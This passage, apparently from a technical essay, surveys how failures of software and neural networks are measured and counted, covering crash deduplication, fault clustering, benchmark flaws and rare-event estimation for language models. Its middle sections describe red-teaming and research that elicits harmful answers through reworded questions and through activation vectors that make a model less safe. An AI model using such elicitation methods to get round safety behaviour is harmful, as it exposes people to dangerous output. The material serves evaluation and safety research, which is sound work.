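For a language model, the top row hardly makes sense, since almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish. Someone has to construct a distribution of prompts, and the result depends on both the model and that distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a second language model to generate prompts from random numbers, which makes the distribution reproducible and lets them compare models on it. When they used a different second model, the failure probabilities changed substantially. They describe their figures as controlled reference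 measures, not estimates of how often a failure occurs in real use.

The attackers' rows come from a different kind of measurement called *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The attackers' success rate depends on their skill and patience as well as on the model, so a better search might find more failures. Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search can show where a model fails but not how probable those failures are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it looked in the wrong place.

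### Adams's data on IBM software

Even an exact failure rate, measured under the right profile, is weak evidence of the number of defects. In *Some Aspects of a Software Reliability Problem*, Petrov, Popova and Petrov (2020) give the extreme case of a single error that makes a program wrong on every input, while other errors can stay hidden for years.

The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams, who studied nine IBM software products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He estimated how long one machine would have to run, on average, before a given defect caused a problem, and sorted the defects into eight classes. For one of the products, the first two columns below give his classes and percentages. The last column follows from them by arithmetic:

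| Average running time before one such defect causes a problem | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

The other eight products had similar distributions. A defect that appears about once every 5,000 years on one machine would appear about once every five years among a thousand customers. The percentages come from a statistical fit, so the figures for the rarest classes are less certain than their decimals suggest.

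Suppose this product has 1,000 defects. Removing the 630 that cause failures least often lowers the failure rate by about 2%. Removing only the 19 that cause failures most often lowers it by about 66%, although 981 defects remain. A program with more defects can also fail less often than one with fewer. A program with a thousand defects that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years fails about once in five years, while a program with a single defect that causes a failure about once in 1.6 years fails about three times as often.

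Adams asked whether customers should install corrections for problems they hadn't met yet. He concluded that this was worthwhile only for the few defects that cause most of the trouble, because every correction risks introducing a new defect. A bug tracker that counts all corrections equally doesn't distinguish those few defects from the rest.

The number of faults in a program also can't be calculated from its failure rate alone, though some statistical bounds on reliability take that number as an input. For a neural network, even drawing up a table like Adams's would be hard, because someone would first have to determine which failures belong to the same defect.

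### Two failing sets with the same rate

Failure regions give a cleaner comparison, since they need no decision about causes. Imagine two networks whose inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1. The first fails inside a single square with sides of 0.1. The second fails inside 10,000 tiny squares with sides of 0.001, spread over an even grid of 100 by 100. Both failing sets cover exactly 1% of the area:

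0.1² = 0.01 and 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01.

A thousand random tests will produce about ten failures for either network, so the failure rate can't distinguish one failure region from 10,000. But the networks behave very differently if the inputs are slightly off, because of noise or an attacker. If each coordinate can shift by up to 0.001, every failing square in effect grows by 0.001 on each side. The large square then covers 0.102², or 1.04%, and the small ones cover 10,000 × 0.003², or 9%. Larger shifts widen the gap:

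| Largest shift per coordinate | Points in or near the one large square | Points in or near the 10,000 small squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1.04% | 9% |
| 0.002 | 1.08% | 25% |
| 0.0045 | 1.19% | 100% |

(The figures assume that the large square isn't at the edge of the input space.)

The failing test inputs contain more information than the failure rate. The first network's ten failures would all lie within one small area, while the second's would be scattered. An engineer who saw scattered failures could rule out a single small region, but ten failures in ten different places would look much the same whether there were a hundred squares or 10,000.

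### Error rate and the nearest error

When inputs have many dimensions, a network can have failures close to almost every input without having a great many failure regions, contrary to what the table might suggest. Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed why in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). The paper was one of several attempts at the time to explain why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images.

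They replaced images with an artificial task. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, one larger than the other, in a space of 500 dimensions, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The inner sphere has a radius of 1. Their theorem concerns any set of errors on it, whatever its shape. If the points are uniformly distributed and the errors make up a share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

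z/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, and in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. So a network that is right on 99% of the sphere has an error very close to a typical point, however its errors are arranged.

Errors are farthest from other points on the sphere when they form a single round cap. Even that cap lies close to nearly every point in high dimensions, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. A single compact region leaves most points far from any error in two dimensions but not in 500, so finding an error next to every test point in 500 dimensions is no evidence that there are many error regions.

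Lowering the error rate helps little. Reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises z to 4.75, which only about doubles the maximum distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points, so by the rule of three its error rate is below about 1.5 in ten million, but a deliberate search still found errors on the spheres.

Nicolas Ford and colleagues applied the idea to photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They considered adding random noise to every colour value in an image, with the noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of an error. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the noise typically moves it by 388σ, which is 167 times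 the 2.33σ distance.

The result covers the noisy versions. To extend it to the original image, Ford and colleagues assumed that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat nearby, which makes the distance 2.33σ there too. Attacks on real image classifiers found errors at roughly the predicted distances. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images come from the same weakness, and proposed that any supposed defence against adversarial examples also be tested on noisy images.

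Both theorems assume a *concentrated* distribution, in which any set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost everything else. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere and bell-curve noise have this property, but photographs might not. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for sets that contain a given share of the images in standard collections but lie close to as few others as possible. They found sets that stay much farther from most images than the errors of real classifiers do. Concentration therefore explains why errors surround a noisy image, but it doesn't force errors to lie close to ordinary photographs, so a network's failure rate on photographs can't simply be converted into a distance.

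### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. A service that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail once a day on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an engineer needs about three million tests without a failure. Showing that it is no higher than one in a billion takes about three billion.

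One way around this is *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for it. Take a made-up model that sometimes fails if a prompt starts with a certain rare word. One prompt in 100,000 starts with it, and the model fails on a quarter of those, so the true failure rate is 1 in 400,000. A thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly show nothing. Instead, the engineer puts the word at the start of half the test prompts. This makes it 50,000 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure. About 125 of the 1,000 tests fail, and the estimate is

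125 × (1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1/400,000.

The method needs a good guess about where the failures are. If the engineer didn't know that a second rare word also caused failures, the test would probably never include that word, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted the choice of one particular next token as the failure, which made it trivial to check exactly whether a run had failed. They drew each token of the prompt independently from a simple distribution, such as one over the tokens of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. They kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and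 allowed each estimation method only the equivalent of 65,536 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would usually produce no failures.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first measures how much each possible token in the prompt raises the model's score for the target and samples helpful tokens more often, treating the positions in the prompt as independent. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk towards higher scores, so it can also find tokens that help only in combination. The first method did better on the smallest model and the second did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

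A third method estimates the probability of a failure without finding one. Just before a language model chooses a token, it reduces the whole prompt to a list of numbers, its final *activation*. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations for n random prompts, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial activations, so 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

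The researchers nevertheless consider this kind of method promising, and illustrate why with a *hash function*, which turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that makes SHA-256, a common hash function, produce a particular number, so importance sampling would fail. But the probability of getting that number is easy to estimate by treating all 2^256 possible outputs as equally likely. In principle, an engineer could likewise know a network's failure rate quite well without being able to name a single failing input, let alone count the defects behind the failures.

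The experiment had two weaknesses. First, the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the error measure couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. That adjustment isn't possible when the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts zeros. They also noticed the second weakness, which is that some of the "true" probabilities are imprecise. A token with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

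Their main addition was a method based on *splitting*, which approaches a rare failure in stages. Eshra and colleagues use the same idea on whole answers, where it is easier to follow. One of the failures they study is an answer that runs on far too long. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and hardly any random prompt produces such an answer:

1. Run a set of random prompts and keep the 10% with the longest answers.
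2. Make small random changes to these prompts until the set is full again, and reject any change that brings an answer back below the current cutoff.
3. Keep the longest 10% of the new set, and repeat until a fair share of the answers exceeds the limit.

If three rounds of selection each keep the top 10% of outputs, and 30% then exceed the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues applied this method to ten open-weight models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 runs can be enough. The method needs no access to a model's internals, but it needs a score that rises as outputs get closer to the failure. Length is such a score, since a 5,000-token answer is a step towards a 10,000-token one. If a model misbehaved only after one exact password, there would be no such score, because wrong passwords would all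 score the same.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations instead of prompts. On Wu and Hilton's test, their estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the earlier methods, but varied more between target tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they not necessarily are. If underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it, recombining activations is the best of these methods.

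Another weakness of the new method is that it may find an activation that would cause the failure even though no actual text produces that activation. All of these comparisons used models with one to four layers and a single forbidden token, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to a modern language model.

### When the same question gets different answers

So far, each input either fails or doesn't. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions. They first took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 random answers to each. A separate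 model judged whether an answer was harmful:

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B has about five failing inputs by the first column and about 232 by the second. With even more tries, the number would probably keep growing, partly because the judge's occasional mistakes would add to it. A count of failing inputs for such a model needs a threshold, such as all questions that get a harmful answer at least once in 1,000 tries.

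To avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every question, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a copy of the model less safe by adding a fixed vector to its activations, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, this matched the results of plain sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

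The researchers then had another language model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million for the original question and 28% for the riskiest rewording. The 28% is the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have inflated it somewhat, but hardly by six orders of magnitude. An engineer who tested only the original wording would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

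### Forecasting from a smaller sample

If wording matters that much, the failures people eventually see may come from a few unusually risky queries that a small test would miss. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a small set of queries to try to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, some queries came closer to failing than others. Suppose an engineer measures these probabilities and finds the following typical values for the riskiest query in sets of different sizes (the numbers are invented):

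| Queries in the set | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−8 |
| 100 | 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 10^−2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^−1, or 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^−0.5, or 32% |

Each time the set grows tenfold, the exponent halves. The forecast assumes that this continues. In general, if Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that

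log(−log Q(n)) = c − d × log n

for two constants c and d. The researchers estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to predict floods larger than any on record. It holds for many distributions, but not for all.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must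 often have missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The same probabilities also give the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, but an engineer searching the set for a bad query would not find one.

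These figures mostly measure the probability that a model will produce one specific sentence per substance, although it could give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. The researchers chose this measure to save computing time. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

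Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of harmful answers, and used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one. Nearly every original question must also have had versions in both sets, since they split the rewordings at random.

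A bigger limitation is that the test queries and the later ones have to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, and they expect attackers to adapt to a model and users to find new uses for it. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

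*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, rather than improving the forecasting method, so that a few new tasks are enough to forecast its worst result on many. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the tasks at random into a small set for making the forecast and a large one that stands in for real use. A model could become more predictable this way without failing less often.

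## Sorting a list of failing inputs into distinct defects

Few people would say that a network that misreads 1,700 photographs has 1,700 defects. Many of the misreadings probably have something in common, and an engineer would rather have a short list of problems than all the photographs. When an automatic tool reports thousands of crashes in a program, programmers group similar crashes and count the groups. Some researchers now count the faults of neural networks in much the same way, though the groups are useful only if the failures in them are real.

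### Failures caused by the test

A test can reject a correct answer, and such a failure is not a defect in the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies had used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model reads the report and the code and writes a repair. Hidden tests check whether the repair fixes the bug and whether the rest of the code still works. The model solves a problem only if every test passes.

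OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, which makes 82:

| Flaw | Share | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 | The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions |
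| The tests check things that nobody asked for | 18.8% | 26 | The tests cover three bugs in a function, but the task describes only one |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | |

The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 of the 500 problems unsolved. If the model failed all 82 flawed problems, only about 14 of its failures would be due to the model itself. If it passed 31 of the 82, about 45 would be.

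A model can also pass a task because it memorised the solution, and the list of failures then lacks an entry it should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI suspects that the model had seen the answers. One of the tasks requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original repairs or task texts. Tests that accept wrong repairs also produce false passes, but the audit was unlikely to find them because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed.

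Expert review doesn't reliably catch such flaws. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, but the 500 that remained still included the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

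Engineers have to remove bad tests before grouping failures, because grouping can make those tests look more convincing. Every repair that lacks a function named `get_annotation` stops with the same import error. A program that groups failures by error message would put them all together, and the group would look like a single defect in the model.

### Grouping crashes

Fuzzing can produce thousands of crashing inputs in a day. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, tries to filter out duplicates by comparing *edges*, which are jumps from one block of code to another. It treats a crash as new if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or skipped an edge that all earlier crashes took. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) describes a program that always crashes in the same function but takes a different path there if the input starts with the letter "a", so AFL counts its one bug as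 two.

The other common method uses the *call stack*, the chain of functions in progress when the program crashes. A tool converts the most recent few functions in the chain into a short code called a *stack hash*, and crashes with the same hash count as the same bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes this as one of the oldest and most widely used methods, but notes that apparently no one had directly tested its assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

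How many functions to include is a matter of choice. In an example from Klees and colleagues, the function `format` damages a piece of text and hands it to `prepare`, which hands it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`. Suppose that the program also contains a second faulty function, which damages the text in its own way before calling `prepare`:

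| Functions in the hash | Crashes through `f` and `g` (one bug) | Crashes from `format` and from the second faulty function (two bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One group, correct | One group, wrong |
| 3 | One group, correct | Two groups, correct |
| 5 | Two groups, wrong | Two groups, correct |

Three stack frames is the right number to hash for this program only because of how it divides its work into functions. Tools usually hash between three and five. Some compute two hashes, a coarse one that tends to merge different bugs and a fine one that tends to split a single bug into several.

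### Patches as an answer key

Klees and colleagues checked both methods on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that turns the names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones. Its developers had since fixed most of its bugs, so the researchers could check the methods' results against the fixes. If an input crashes the program before a patch but not after it, the input belongs to the bug that the patch fixed.

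The researchers built 812 versions of the program and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every one, about 46 million runs. They used AddressSanitizer and a similar tool so that a memory error counted as a crash even when the program survived it. They also read every patch that stopped a crash to see whether it fixed more than one bug, and split one large patch into five.

| What they counted | Number |
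|---|---|
| Crashing inputs | 57,142 |
| "Unique" crashes by AFL's rule | 57,044 |
| Stack hashes, using three functions | 595 |
| Bugs, going by the patches | 9 |

AFL's rule looks worse here than it does in daily use, because AFL applies it within a single run and the table pools many runs. Stack hashes did much better but still gave a total 66 times too high. They also made the opposite mistake, as the figures for five of the nine bugs show:

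| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that occur with no other bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Counting hashes gave far too high a number of bugs and could still leave one out. An engineer who looked at one input per hash would have studied bug B hundreds of times, but could have missed bug G altogether because both of its hashes also occur with other bugs. About 16% of all hashes occur with more than one bug.

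Such errors can also mislead someone who only wants to compare two tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, produced many more "unique" crashes than the original, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference could have been due to chance. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers, of which seven used AFL's rule and seven used stack hashes.

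Counting bugs by the patches that fixed them is also imperfect. After the last patch, 98 of the inputs still crashed the program, and the number of bugs behind them is unknown. Four others stopped crashing after changes that seemed unrelated. The count also depends on how the developers divided their work into patches, and Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective. These problems are far too small to explain the difference between 9 and 595, but Klees and colleagues examined only one program this way.

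Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) compares six fuzzers by the number of crashes with different call stacks, and identifies each bug by its whole stack. For guetzli, one of the programs it tests, the count is 264 for one fuzzer and 8 for another. The whole stack separates crashes even more finely than three functions do, so the 264 crashes could come from a handful of bugs.

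### Clusters of misread images

A network has no history of small patches that could serve as an answer key. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, start instead from the assumption that images misread for the same reason look alike. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network on its training images and its test images, and collect all the images it misreads.
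2. Feed these images to VGG-16, a separate network that other researchers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. VGG-16 describes each image with 512 numbers, called features. Add two more numbers, for the image's true class and the class that the tested network chose.
3. Compress the 514 numbers to a few with a method called UMAP, which tries to keep similar images close together.
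4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, a program that looks for crowded areas separated by emptier ones. It labels images outside the crowded areas as noise, and the researchers delete these.
5. Count each remaining cluster as one fault.

Seven made-up failures on a line, at positions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 20, show how grouping by density works. If neighbouring points in a cluster can be at most 1 apart and a cluster needs at least three points, there are two clusters and the point at 20 is noise. Raising the distance to 4 merges the first six points into one cluster. Keeping the distance at 1 but requiring four points per cluster makes all seven failures noise. HDBSCAN tries many distances instead of using a fixed one and keeps the clusters that persist longest, but the user still chooses the minimum cluster size.

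Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the method to six combinations of network and image collection. The networks included LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which are small, classic image classifiers. The image collections included Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Network | Misread training images | Misread test images | Test images deleted as noise | Clusters |
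|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

On the same digits, LeNet-1 misclassified 22% more images than LeNet-5, but its failures formed 61% more clusters. LeNet-1 may have more kinds of defect, or its failures may have fallen into smaller clusters. The two CIFAR-10 networks have almost the same number of clusters. Comparisons between datasets are even harder to interpret, because about 87% of the digits LeNet-5 misclassified come from the training images, compared with only 5% of the house numbers it misclassified.

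The count can vary widely with the choice of settings. The researchers tried more than 500 combinations for each network and picked the best using two scores that reward compact, well-separated clusters, and by inspecting charts of the features in each cluster. Compactness is a reasonable criterion for a cluster, but it is not evidence that the failures in it share a cause. The seven points on the line form two compact groups whatever caused the failures.

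UMAP also makes dense areas harder to interpret. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), which compares many versions of this procedure, says UMAP's main limitation is that it doesn't preserve the density of the data. HDBSCAN then relies on density to find clusters.

Most of the information used to group the images comes from VGG-16, which describes what each image looks like. The tested network contributes only its wrong answer. If two networks both classify the same photograph of a frog as a cat, the photograph gets the same 514 numbers for both, even if one network reacted to the background and the other to the frog's outline. Some of the procedures in the 2023 comparison avoid this problem by grouping images according to *heatmaps*, which estimate how much each unit in the tested network contributed to its answer. These procedures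 need access to the inside of the network, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to do without.

They regard the number of clusters as a minimum, because the deleted images may have other causes. If every deleted test image had its own cause, the 12-layer network would have 243 faults instead of 187. But the number is a minimum only if no two clusters share a cause. Stack hashes did not meet this condition on cxxfilt, where one bug produced 362 different hashes.

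### Retraining on one cluster

The researchers tested whether clusters correspond to causes. They took one cluster, added 85% of its images to the original training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times with different random selections and averaged the results. If the images in a cluster share a fault that other clusters don't have, retraining should help much more with the held-back images than with images from other clusters.

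| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

Before retraining, every one of these accuracies was zero, since the clusters contain only misread images. (The first figure seems to be a slip. The paper's results for the ten individual clusters average 64.64%, which makes little difference to the argument.)

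The gap of almost 40 percentage points is evidence that the clusters are useful. An engineer who wants a network to do better on a particular kind of image can expect more improvement from adding images of that kind than from adding others. The gap does not show whether the clusters match causes one to one.

The researchers describe no control in which they retrained the networks on the original training set alone and measured how many misread images came out right. The original network got every image in the experiment wrong, so almost any further training would correct some of them. The researchers suggest that the 28% to 30% correction rate on other clusters comes from fixing related faults, but retraining by itself might have produced most of it.

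The result for the same cluster may also have a simpler explanation. The true class is one of the numbers used for clustering, so many clusters probably consist mostly of images from one class. After extra training on misclassified frog images, a network may answer "frog" more often. This would correct many of the held-out frog images without removing a defect specific to that cluster. Training on the same number of misclassified frog images from other clusters, then testing on the same held-out images, would help test this explanation.

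Some of the held-back images may not have been new to the network either. The clusters include misread training images, and the retraining used the whole original training set. Unless the researchers removed those images, which they don't mention doing, the network was partly tested on images it was also trained on. For ResNet20, 61% of all misread images came from the training set. This should affect both columns of the table, so it casts more doubt on the accuracies than on the gap between them.

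The test for separate causes is weaker still, because it averages over all the other clusters. The 12-layer network has 187 clusters. Suppose two of them had the same cause, so that retraining on one also raised accuracy on the other to 66%. The average over the 186 other clusters would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Someone could therefore split a cluster into two random halves and count two faults, and the average would show almost no sign of the mistake. A table of results for each pair of clusters would reveal it.

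Finally, the researchers tested only the ten largest clusters of each network, about one in twenty, because many others were too small. The 12-layer network's clusters contain about 15 images on average, so 15% of an average cluster is about two images. The smaller, untested clusters make up most of the count and are the most likely to change with the settings. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is indirect and that the estimate's accuracy cannot be checked directly.

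### The same count in later work

The 2021 paper used the count to study which test images to choose. A person has to label each image by hand, so it helps to choose ones that reveal many different faults. The paper found that sets with more varied VGG-16 features included images from more clusters, for every network and set size tested, although the correlations were modest (mostly between 25% and 40%).

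One would expect some such connection because the clusters come from the same VGG-16 features. To check for this, the researchers clustered all the test images, including those the networks classified correctly, and found that sets that covered more of these general clusters did not also cover more fault clusters. This makes the most obvious explanation less likely, but it doesn't replace a measure of faults that is independent of VGG-16.

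The count has since become a standard measure within this group of researchers. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare ways of choosing test images, and proposes a method that selects for variety in VGG-16 features. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict what share of a network's faults a set of images will reveal, which assumes the faults can be counted.

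In May 2026, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, still counted one fault per cluster, with the original program and settings:

| Images | Network | "Total faults" |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 319 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet152 | 690 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet101 | 5,801 |

*CAFD* describes the clusters more confidently than the 2021 paper, which speaks of an approximation with indirect support. *CAFD* reports that failures in the same cluster stem from the same root cause and that failures in different clusters stem from distinct ones.

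The ImageNet results suggest that the unit being counted is very small. When the method picks 500 test images that the network is likely to misread, these reveal about 405 different faults, or roughly four for every five images. Counting faults is therefore not very different from counting misread photographs. Grouping failures was meant to produce a list short enough for an engineer to work through, and a list of 5,801 root causes would be of little use.

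*CAFD* gives a sound argument against counting failures. One cause can produce many wrong answers, so a test set with many failures may keep exposing the same weakness. This is a good reason to look for variety in test images, but it doesn't show that the number of clusters equals the number of causes.

### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can better check how a program groups failures if they cause the failures themselves. In the 2023 comparison of clustering procedures, researchers took test images that a network processed correctly, altered them in ways the network couldn't handle, such as blurring them, and mixed the resulting failures. Each kind of alteration is a *failure scenario*. The researchers know which scenario each image belongs to, but they don't give the clustering program this information.

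They judge the result by two measures. The *purity* of a cluster is the largest share of its images that come from a single scenario. A scenario is *covered* if it makes up the majority of at least one cluster, since an engineer who looks through that cluster should then notice what the images have in common. A made-up set of 100 failures shows what these measures can detect:

| Cluster | Blurred images | Dark images | Scratched images | Purity |
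|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 71% |

The count of three clusters for three scenarios is correct only because two mistakes cancel out. The blurred images have two clusters and the scratched ones have none. Coverage reveals the missing scenario, but neither coverage nor purity penalizes the extra cluster. If every image had its own cluster, both measures would be perfect and the count would be 100. The measures suit an engineer who wants to find every kind of failure and doesn't mind looking at some of them twice.

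Rare scenarios are the hardest to find with density clustering, which needs enough similar images to form a dense region. The researchers therefore also vary how many images each scenario contributes. A scenario that appears in only a few test images may still cause an accident once the network is in use.

Planted failures are probably easier to sort than natural ones. Blur is visible in the picture, so a program that groups pictures by appearance has a good chance of finding it. A natural failure may have a cause that leaves no common trace in the images, such as a set of wrongly labelled training examples. The researchers include a separate test with failures that the networks already had, but nobody can be certain what caused those. Some of the procedures also limit in advance how many defects they can find. K-means, a clustering program, needs the number of clusters to be set beforehand,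 and the researchers tried values between 5 and 35.

### Slices

Another drawback of failure clusters is that they contain only failures. If a network misreads 60 signs in the snow but reads another 6,000 snowy signs correctly, snow may have little to do with the errors. An engineer who sees only the cluster of 60 may still conclude that snow is the problem.

Machine-learning researchers therefore also look for *slices*, which are groups of similar inputs, right and wrong answers together, on which a network does worse than average. Programs that search for such groups without being told what to look for are called slice discovery methods. *CAFD* calculates something similar for concepts described in words. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to find the ten concepts that best match each image. For every concept, it then computes

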